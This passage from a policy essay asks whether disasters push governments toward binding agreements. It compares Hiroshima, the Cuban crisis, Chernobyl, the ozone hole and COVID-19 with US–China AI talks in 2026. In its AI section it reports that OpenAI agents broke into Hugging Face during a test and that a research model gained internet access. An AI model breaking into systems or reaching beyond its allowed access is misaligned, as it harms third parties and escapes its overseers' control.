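Each proposal would have left one side exposed until the other kept its promise. Under Baruch's proposal, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had the only bombs. If the Americans had then changed their minds, they would have kept their monopoly and learned where the Soviet factories were. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building some. This is a commitment problem, and it was worse because both governments knew what the bomb could do. On 1 July, soon after the talks began, the United States tested another atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll in the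 Pacific.

The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was never adopted.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments expected different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. According to one, Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Others emphasise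 secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, an American congressional study from the 1970s, gives a more favorable account and describes the plan as a serious attempt. Both judgments may be right about different people, since some American officials sincerely wanted international control and others expected the Soviets to refuse. But a more generous plan might not have succeeded either. Stalin had ordered a bomb ten months before Baruch presented the plan, though historians have seen much less of the Soviet government's reasoning than of the American debate.

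Hiroshima changed what officials would propose more than what their governments would accept. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, seriously discussed handing them to an international body, which would have seemed absurd a few years earlier.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. Messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, so some of the final messages went out over public radio. The two governments agreed on a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, on 20 June 1963. On 5 August, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

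Unlike Hiroshima, the crisis threatened both superpowers at the same time. Their response fits the wider finding that leaders learn most from their own experience.

The crisis was only one cause of the test ban. It sped up a negotiation that the three governments had begun in 1958 and that was already half finished. They had also voluntarily stopped testing for almost three years. Public fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test covered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash.

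The treaty also let both sides keep most of what they valued. Kennedy had wanted to ban all tests, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans asked for at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. They settled for banning the tests that each side could detect from outside, and went on testing underground. Each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it.

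The Cuban missile crisis led the Soviet Union to accept a hotline and a test ban, but also to speed up its arms buildup. Soviet leaders had backed down partly because the United States had many more missiles. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again, and the Soviet Union then built missiles until it had roughly caught up.

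The Option Space argues that these first measures were the basis for later agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Countries without nuclear weapons took on the heaviest obligation under the treaty, since they promised never to acquire any. The two explanations are compatible, but if Boudreaux and colleagues are right, the crisis alone would not have been enough to produce the treaty.

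### Chernobyl and the accidents without a treaty

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 harmed nobody abroad and led to no treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body set up in 1957, reviewed its voluntary safety standards and began sending teams of experts to countries that invited them. In 1984 and 1985, it published guidelines on how countries should report accidents that crossed borders and help each other afterward. The guidelines were not binding, and the Soviet government ignored them when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986.

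The fallout spread from Ukraine and Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany. The Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people that year and later moved about 210,000 more. They did not tell neighbouring countries about the accident for two days. Workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden then detected unusual radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident under pressure from Sweden.

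On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions. One requires a government to promptly tell other countries about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across its borders, including when, where and how it happened. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help. A government asked for help must answer quickly but may refuse.

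Neither convention required any country to close or alter a reactor. The duty to report also excludes accidents with nuclear weapons, which governments can choose whether to disclose. The negotiators moved quickly partly because they avoided the activities that governments most wanted to protect.

They also had a good place to negotiate, the IAEA. The Option Space points out that the Soviet Union was already a member, and that the agency had technical experts whom both sides trusted and staff who could draft a treaty. They could start from the text of the 1984 and 1985 guidelines. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to repair the damage to his reputation for openness, and he called for an early warning system in a televised speech less than three weeks after the explosion.

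Governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on binding rules about safety itself. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires them to keep a national regulator and to report to one another on their plants, but it has no penalties for breaking it. Reactors of the Chernobyl type stayed in use much longer, and governments gave them up mostly when they got something in return. Ukraine shut the last one at Chernobyl in December 2000, after Western governments had promised it money, and Lithuania closed its two as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia still runs several.

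Chernobyl may have helped bring about one much more demanding agreement. In December 1987, Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases. Gorbachev later wrote that Chernobyl had made him see more clearly what a nuclear war would do. This is probably the best example of a disaster encouraging rivals to accept verified limits. But Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident, and talks on these missiles had begun in 1981. The disaster had also happened in his own country, and the treaty covered only a small part of each side's arsenal.

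Fukushima had much less effect on international law than Chernobyl, although both accidents received the top severity rating. More than 150,000 people left their homes in 2011, but little radiation reached other countries. The IAEA's members adopted a non-binding action plan. In 2013, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to prevent large releases of radiation and that older plants be upgraded toward the same standard. The United States, Russia and other countries objected. In 2015, the convention's members adopted the Swiss aims in a non-binding declaration instead.

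The European Union had made similar rules binding on its own members in 2014. It already had the power to pass such laws, and its members did not have to negotiate a new treaty with the United States or Russia. The IAEA was larger and more experienced in 2011 than in 1986, yet its members would not use it to impose stricter standards on their own reactors. This suggests that the IAEA's help after Chernobyl depended on what governments were asking it to do.

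### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the clearest case of countries limiting something valuable. It controlled chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had proposed that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, a gas that blocks ultraviolet light. The expected harm was a large increase in skin cancer over many decades, and nobody could identify a particular victim.

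Chemical companies held off most regulation for ten years. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Richer countries promised to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, and poorer countries got ten more years to comply. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join.

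The discovery of the ozone hole made the problem urgent to the public, but it may have done more to strengthen the treaty than to create it. When negotiators met in Montreal, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. The convincing measurements came just afterward, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely and to help poorer countries pay for the change.

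CFCs were also unusually easy to give up. DuPont, the largest producer, expected to sell substitutes and switched from opposing international limits to supporting them. The Option Space adds that US Secretary of State George Shultz persuaded a government that usually disliked regulation, and that Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN environment programme, brokered the compromises. Countries have since phased out 98 percent of the chemicals compared with 1990 levels.

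The American government also had little reason to fear that other countries would take advantage of its restraint. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would bring the United States more than a trillion dollars in benefits, at a cost of about 21 billion, even if it acted alone. An agreement increased the gain, but the cuts were worth making without one. In an AI race, a government that expects to lose by slowing down alone faces a much harder choice.

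### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed around seven million people (UN Geneva, 2025). It harmed every major power, which should have made cooperation easier. In December 2021, member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They finished the text on 16 April 2025, after 13 formal rounds of negotiation (IISD, 2025).

The last dispute was about whether governments could make manufacturers share their technology in a crisis. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) reports that negotiators worked for more than 24 hours without a break and without settling it. They resolved it days later with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". On 19 May, a committee approved the agreement by 124 votes to none. Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, Israel and Italy among the 11 countries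 that abstained. The full assembly adopted the agreement the next day. The United States had announced in January that it was leaving WHO and is not part of the agreement.

*World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), from PAHO, WHO's regional body for the Americas, quotes two of the agreement's main provisions. Manufacturers that join a new sharing system would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic. The agreement does not let WHO order a country to change its laws, close its borders or impose a lockdown.

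As of early December 2026, the agreement binds no country, because countries cannot sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that come from studying them. They were supposed to finish the annex in May 2026, but WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records that they gave themselves another year, with the option of finishing sooner at a special session. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that nine rounds since July 2025 have ended without agreement. The Brazilian co-chair saw substantial progress in the latest round, in November, and more rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027.

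The countries disagree about what they should get in return for sharing pathogens. Cullinan (2026) explains in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that African governments insist that access to pathogens and a share of the benefits are inseparable. They have proposed that countries keep control of their samples and data, and that manufacturers sign a contract with WHO before using either. Third World Network (2026), which campaigns for developing countries, blames the delay partly on rich countries' reluctance to accept binding contracts at that stage.

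Even after countries adopt the annex, 60 of them will have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco treaty, the only earlier one negotiated under the same article of its constitution, took almost two years to enter into force. If countries adopt the annex in May 2027 and ratify at the same pace, the agreement will take effect in early 2029, nine years after the pandemic began. The resolution that adopted the agreement includes a request that governments follow it voluntarily if another pandemic comes first (WHO, 2025).

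Countries agreed faster on rules for warning of outbreaks. SARS, a related disease, killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003. Within two years, WHO's members had revised the International Health Regulations, which now require a government to report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. After COVID-19, they amended the regulations again to add a new level of alert, the pandemic emergency. The amendments have bound most countries since September 2025, but the agreement on sharing vaccines still needs signatures.

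### Five conditions for an agreement

The Option Space tries to explain why some warning shots lead to international agreements and others do not. It starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics come together. It then proposes five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

1. An institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together already exists.
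2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The interests of the main governments are aligned.
5. A technical or political solution is available.

These conditions fit some of the cases better than others.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Aligned interests | Solution | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | No | Yes | No | No | Proposed, but disputed | None between the superpowers for years |
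| Cuban crisis, 1962 | No | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline and test ban within ten months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Domestic only | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet proved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol within 28 months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force |
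| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Proposed, but disputed | No new worldwide safety treaty |

An existing institution helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient. Three governments negotiated the test ban directly, in under two weeks of talks in Moscow. WHO had decades of experience when COVID-19 appeared, yet talks on a pandemic agreement have taken years. An institution probably matters more when many countries have to agree. For a deal between the United States and China, it might matter mainly for providing inspectors both could accept.

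A clear cause is also neither sufficient nor necessary for an agreement. Everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, while the governments at Montreal acted before they knew what had caused the ozone hole. But Washington and Beijing quarrelled over whether COVID-19 had come from an animal or a laboratory, and the Option Space describes this as a notable barrier to cooperation. Governments may be able to act despite an uncertain cause when no government is being blamed for the catastrophe.

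Aligned interests fit the results best, since they were present in every case that soon produced a binding agreement. But the fit is partly due to hindsight, because people judge whether interests were aligned after they know the result. Someone writing in early 1986 might have said that Cold War hostility ruled out a treaty with Moscow on nuclear accidents. Unless observers can tell before the negotiations whether interests are aligned, saying that they were aligned adds little to saying that an agreement followed.

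Seven events are also too few to show which conditions matter, since five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations. The Option Space itself describes the conditions as a rough map, not a predictive model. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly treat the early nuclear years as a single observation that one large shock could have changed.

### The trouble with famous cases

The Option Space selected cases that were well documented, often mentioned by people in AI governance, and followed by varying degrees of cooperation. The variety is a strength, since cases that all led to treaties could show nothing about failure. But selecting often-mentioned cases can exaggerate how often treaties follow disasters, because people often remember a disaster for the treaty it produced. Suppose that 10 of 100 severe disasters lead to a treaty, and that people remember 8 of those 10 but only 10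 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 18 remembered disasters, or 44 percent, led to a treaty, compared with 10 percent of all 100.

Some disasters have led to little international agreement. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet weapons plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area, but the government kept the explosion secret for three decades. In December 1984, gas from an American-owned pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The International Labour Organization did not adopt a convention on major industrial accidents until 1993, and few countries have ratified it.

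Other cases show that disasters can lead to stricter rules fairly quickly. The Titanic sank in April 1912, and by January 1914 thirteen countries had signed a convention that required lifeboats for everyone on board and a constant radio watch on large ships. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect, but later versions still govern shipping. Ships from many countries used the same routes, and their owners could adopt these rules without giving up their business.

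States have also agreed to military limits without a catastrophe. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, which the United States had already given up because it thought they had little military use. The treaty had no system of verification, and the Soviet Union, which still wanted the weapons, secretly expanded its programme after signing.

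### Promises to warn and promises to stop

Governments seem to accept duties to warn one another much sooner than limits on activities they value. Five months after Chernobyl, they agreed to report nuclear accidents, but they took eight years to write binding safety rules. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis but took almost ten years to agree on the first limits on long-range missiles. After COVID-19, a new system of alerts took effect before an agreement on sharing vaccines.

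Suppose eleven neighbouring countries each have a 1 percent chance a year of an accident that affects the others. A country that promptly reports its accident loses 50 units through embarrassment and lost trade, and each neighbour that receives the warning saves 20. Under a duty to report, each government expects to lose 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 a year from its own reports and gain 10 × 0.01 × 20 = 2 from its neighbours' warnings. It therefore benefits from the agreement even if it dislikes the idea of confessing to its own accidents. A promise to close its reactors would impose a loss every year, whether or not anyone had an accident.

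Governments can also easily break promises that required little of them. Once an accident has happened, the government responsible faces the full loss of 50, and its neighbours' future warnings may seem less valuable. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that one of its plants was responsible. WHO first learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website, not from a formal report by the Chinese government.

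Governments have agreed to limits more easily when they could keep most of what they wanted. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground, refrigerator makers bought other chemicals, and shipowners added lifeboats. A US–Chinese channel for communicating about AI incidents would likewise let both countries keep building more capable systems. They might accept required safety tests for the same reason, if the tests did not slow one side more than the other.

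Verified limits on the most capable AI would require governments to give up something they value that has no obvious substitute. Of the proposals that followed these catastrophes, the Baruch Plan came closest to requiring this. The Soviet Union refused to give up its chance of getting the bomb while the United States still had it, and the United States refused to give up its bombs before it could check what the Soviets were doing.

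## What governments have done after AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The agreement came two months after AI agents broke into a company's computers, and news reports on the talks have mentioned the break-in. Judging by earlier catastrophes, an agreement to share warnings without limiting AI itself is about what one would expect.

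The events of 2026 are a direct but small test of the expectation that a catastrophe would bring nations to cooperate, since none of the incidents was as severe as the argument assumes. Governments that did little after a break-in might do far more after a disaster that killed thousands. But they might also find it harder to cooperate, because they would have more to blame each other for.

### From the Beijing summit to the Hugging Face break-in

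In April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the model raised concern at high levels in both the US and China. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, and their governments agreed to hold new talks on AI safety but announced few details. The agreement was probably loose, since *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalising it.

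American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency, to discuss the risks of AI, although no AI disaster had prompted the meeting.

In July, 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lim and Kok describe the agents as an autonomous swarm. The break-in happened during an OpenAI test, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI.

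There seems to be little dispute about whose agents were responsible for the break-in, but people have drawn different lessons from it. A UN-backed scientific panel warned in response that current safeguards were "unravelling". Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the bigger risk is that a few companies and countries control powerful AI. His staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, whose developers keep the weights secret, but the models' safeguards hindered them. They used an open Chinese model instead (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). People have therefore used the same incident to argue for controlling the most capable models more tightly and for sharing open ones more widely.

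The break-in cannot have caused the two governments to agree to hold talks, because they had agreed two months earlier, but it may have influenced the agenda. By early September, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. It had also suggested that American and Chinese developers should "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks, according to a source in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The July break-in could explain this agenda, but Mythos could explain it equally well.

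### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

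A developer that stops after its own failure behaves much as the record of wars and accidents would suggest. OpenAI seems mainly to have learned how to do the same work more safely, which Levy would call simple learning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that the company had slowed development before and would again. Roytburg points out that this weakens the industry's usual argument that companies are locked in a race. But a company can make up for an eleven-day pause fairly easily, so the pauses do not show that it would accept falling behind.

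Developers not involved in the July incident disagreed with one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose models were not involved, published an essay on 12 September calling for AI development to slow down for safety reasons. This is only weak evidence that onlookers can draw the larger lesson, because Amodei had been warning about the dangers of AI for years. According to Roytburg, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, did not share the view that Altman and Amodei took to the Security Council.

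### The weekend talks and the Washington summit

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Two weeks earlier, a White House official had denied that any AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month. After the meeting, Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established a dialogue on AI, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

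Xi began a state visit to the United States three days later. When it ended, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the leaders met.

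The channel came after the July break-in, which may have helped cause it. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit produced a two-month extension of the trade truce and a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Two governments trying to improve relations might have agreed to an AI channel even if there had been no incident.

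Suppose that after the May summit the governments had a 50 percent chance of agreeing on a channel by the end of September, and the break-in raised this to 70 percent. If the break-in never prevented an agreement, then out of every 100 cases like this one, 70 would end with a channel, and 50 of those would have done so without the break-in. The break-in would have made the difference in the other 20, so the chance that it did so here would be 20 in 70, or about 29 percent. If the original chance had been 10 percent, the chance that the break-in made the difference would be 60 in 70, or about 86 percent. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the break-in, but the agreement in May suggests that the original chance was not very low.

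OpenAI's second pause is an even less likely cause of the talks, since it began on the day Bessent and He met, and the United States had been preparing for them for weeks.

The 1963 hotline followed a crisis that could have destroyed both superpowers, but nothing comparable preceded the AI channel. This is mildly encouraging for people who want cooperation without waiting for a disaster. It also means that a new channel after a larger AI disaster would be weak evidence that the disaster had changed anyone's mind.

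### What the channel could do

Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that the channel could work without strategic trust between the two countries, because it only requires them to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. Named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help each side find out early in a crisis what had happened and what the other intended. If an AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, for example, Washington could say so before Beijing decided the attack was deliberate.

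Earlier lines of communication between the United States and China have often failed in crises. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In both cases China did not want to talk, so better equipment would not have helped.

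Another difficulty for the AI channel is that private companies run most of the systems that could cause an incident. In July, one company's agents broke into another's systems, and neither government could have warned the other until one of the companies told someone. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan did not involve the private sector and that the channel would do little to reduce competition.

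In mid-November, the governments also still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a published threshold, it isn't clear whether an incident like the July break-in would call for an alert.

### Each country describes the other as the problem

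The same months were full of hostile statements. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly on the AI industry.

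A proposal for restraint can itself become part of the dispute, as Amodei's essay did. He wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping its restrictions on advanced chip sales, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan on similar grounds.

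Trump has rejected limits more directly. He has said that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, and that the country that leads in AI "wins". On 22 September, two days after Bessent proposed the notification system, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of 24 September he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi stood beside him hours later and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

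These statements suggest that Trump would rather win alone than hold back together with others. If so, the July break-in did not change the preference that matters most for the fourth premise, whatever effect it had on his Treasury secretary, Bessent. Bessent sees little conflict between holding talks and racing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November he said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Yudkowsky and Soares had imagined companies responding to a disaster in much the same way.

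If Chinese officials want to distance themselves from the July break-in, they can just as easily point out that the agents belonged to an American company and that a Chinese model helped the victims defend themselves.

This hostility does not prove that the incidents made cooperation harder. The accusations of copying are about who owns the technology, and the two countries were quarrelling over AI chips long before July. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again and extended them to data centres abroad that Chinese customers can rent. It did so amid spying allegations, unrelated to AI safety, surrounding the American chip company Nvidia. The governments still talked despite the rivalry, and Bessent and He met twelve days after the accusations of copying.

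### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

The next session of the dialogue was due in November, when Trump and Xi were to meet again at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

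Xi and Trump met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump again opposed global regulation at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

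Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session of the dialogue, shared testing methods or a working channel. The promised exchange may have taken place quietly or as part of other meetings, but by 21 November there was no public sign that it had produced anything. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent did announce one result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement. Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise, if both sides see it as one, extends an older principle to other military operations. Both countries probably give up little by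 making it, because commanders have their own reasons to want control over their weapons. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check whether a person had made a decision or had just approved a system's recommendation.

### How far the cooperation went

Most of what governments and companies did in 2026 belongs at the weak end of the scale from communication to verified limits.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Who took it | Form of cooperation |
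|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agreement to hold AI talks | United States and China | Communication |
| August and September | Pauses in training | OpenAI | None, one company acting alone |
| 21 September | Declaration that AI must stay under human control | 22 countries | Shared principle |
| 25–26 September | Announcement of dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Communication |
| 29 September | White House Accord | American companies and the US government | None between states; voluntary domestic commitments |
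| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | United States and China, according to Bessent | Shared standard, with no announced checks |

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump on 29 September, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

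Five days before he signed the accord, Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, so his public statements may understate what his government is willing to do at home. The accord resembles the institute that American nuclear companies founded after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. It binds no foreign company, and China has promised nothing in return, so it is not international cooperation. Its audits could eventually produce some of the records that a verified treaty would need, but China would have little reason to trust auditors whom American companies had chosen and paid.

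Countries at the United Nations asked for more than the two leading powers accepted. Finland and Norway led the 22 countries that adopted the declaration on human control on 21 September. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump was the clearest doubter in New York that week. The declaration and Guterres's call came soon after the July break-in, and Aguirre's account directly links the scientific panel's warning to it. But the strongest statements came mostly from people who were already worried, so they are weak evidence that the break-in served as a warning shot.

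China has been building a separate group. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 member countries include no major Western democracies. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so the break-in can't have been the reason for it. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Such countries might see an agreement restricting the most capable models as a way of keeping them behind.

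Only Amodei's proposal to the Security Council on 23 September reached the strong end of the scale. He suggested that countries start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and after that a global system of alerts. The United States and China started with the alerts, which they could agree on without letting anyone inspect their laboratories.

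## Whether the lesson of war applies to an AI race

Governments at war seldom give up because another country has lost. Competitors in an AI race have one of the same main reasons to continue, because a side that stops alone may end up at its rival's mercy. But when a country loses a war, others usually conclude that it was weaker. An AI disaster might instead convince them that the technology is dangerous whoever has it. The lesson of war therefore applies best to a disaster that cripples one competitor and seems to leave the others safe.

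### How an AI race differs from a war

| | War | AI race | Effect on the chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | An enemy, who gains by it | Possibly a developer's own system, with no winner | Raises it |
| Cost of stopping | Often territory, or the government itself | Little, if both sides stop | Raises it |
| Sacrifices so far | Many lives | Mostly money | Raises it |
| Another side's setback | Hurts its allies and helps its enemies | Helps every competitor, if the harm stays local | Lowers it |
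| Competitors | States and armed groups | Companies as well as states | Could do either |
| Chance of a second lesson | Usually good | Possibly none | Could do either |

A government that watches a rival lose control of an AI system has reason to fear losing control of its own, whereas Germany's collapse gave Japan's leaders no reason to fear losing control of their own weapons. The record of wars therefore probably understates what onlookers could learn from an AI accident. Nuclear accidents are a closer comparison, although onlookers often blamed those on local causes. A deliberate AI attack by a hostile state or a terrorist group would be much more like a defeat in war, because somebody would have gained by it and the victim would have a reason to arm.

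Countries would also lose less by stopping an AI race than by stopping a war. If the United States and China both slowed down, each would keep roughly the position it had. Neither government has to justify many deaths by winning, although leaders who have promised victory might still find it awkward to stop.

Japan kept fighting after Germany surrendered, even though losing its ally left it worse off. AI developers have more reason to continue after a rival's accident, because if regulators shut the rival down, its competitors gain customers, staff and time.

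Companies add more competitors to the race, but they also answer to governments. Hirohito could order his armies to stop, and Washington or Beijing could similarly order all of its own developers to slow down at once, though nobody can give such an order to both governments. Some developers might welcome an order from their government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call in September for slower development. More than 1,300 people had also signed a letter urging the American government to back international work on the tools for slowing development. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

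An AI race could end in a disaster that, unlike most defeats in war, leaves nobody to learn from it. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to act beforehand that they lacked with most earlier technologies. Politicians who put off regulating factories or aircraft rarely risked their own lives, but an AI catastrophe could kill them and their families.

### What a disaster would have to do

People can disagree about whether an event was a warning at all. As *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry* points out, one person's warning shot is another's minor bug that a developer can easily patch. An event would have to pass several tests before it led governments to hold AI back:

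1. It is likely enough to happen.
2. It happens while governments can still act.
3. It makes a vivid impression.
4. It happens suddenly, so that people do not get used to it by degrees.
5. It surprises the people who doubted the danger.
6. They attribute it to AI.
7. It turns them against building more capable AI.
8. Somebody has a workable response ready.

A pandemic that terrorists started with an AI model's help would easily be vivid and sudden enough, but it would probably be too hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and here they would have to trace the pathogen and then show that a model had given help that mattered. A careful terrorist could split the work among several accounts, or use an open model that no company monitors. Doctors would also want AI to help develop treatments, so the pandemic might increase support for building AI.

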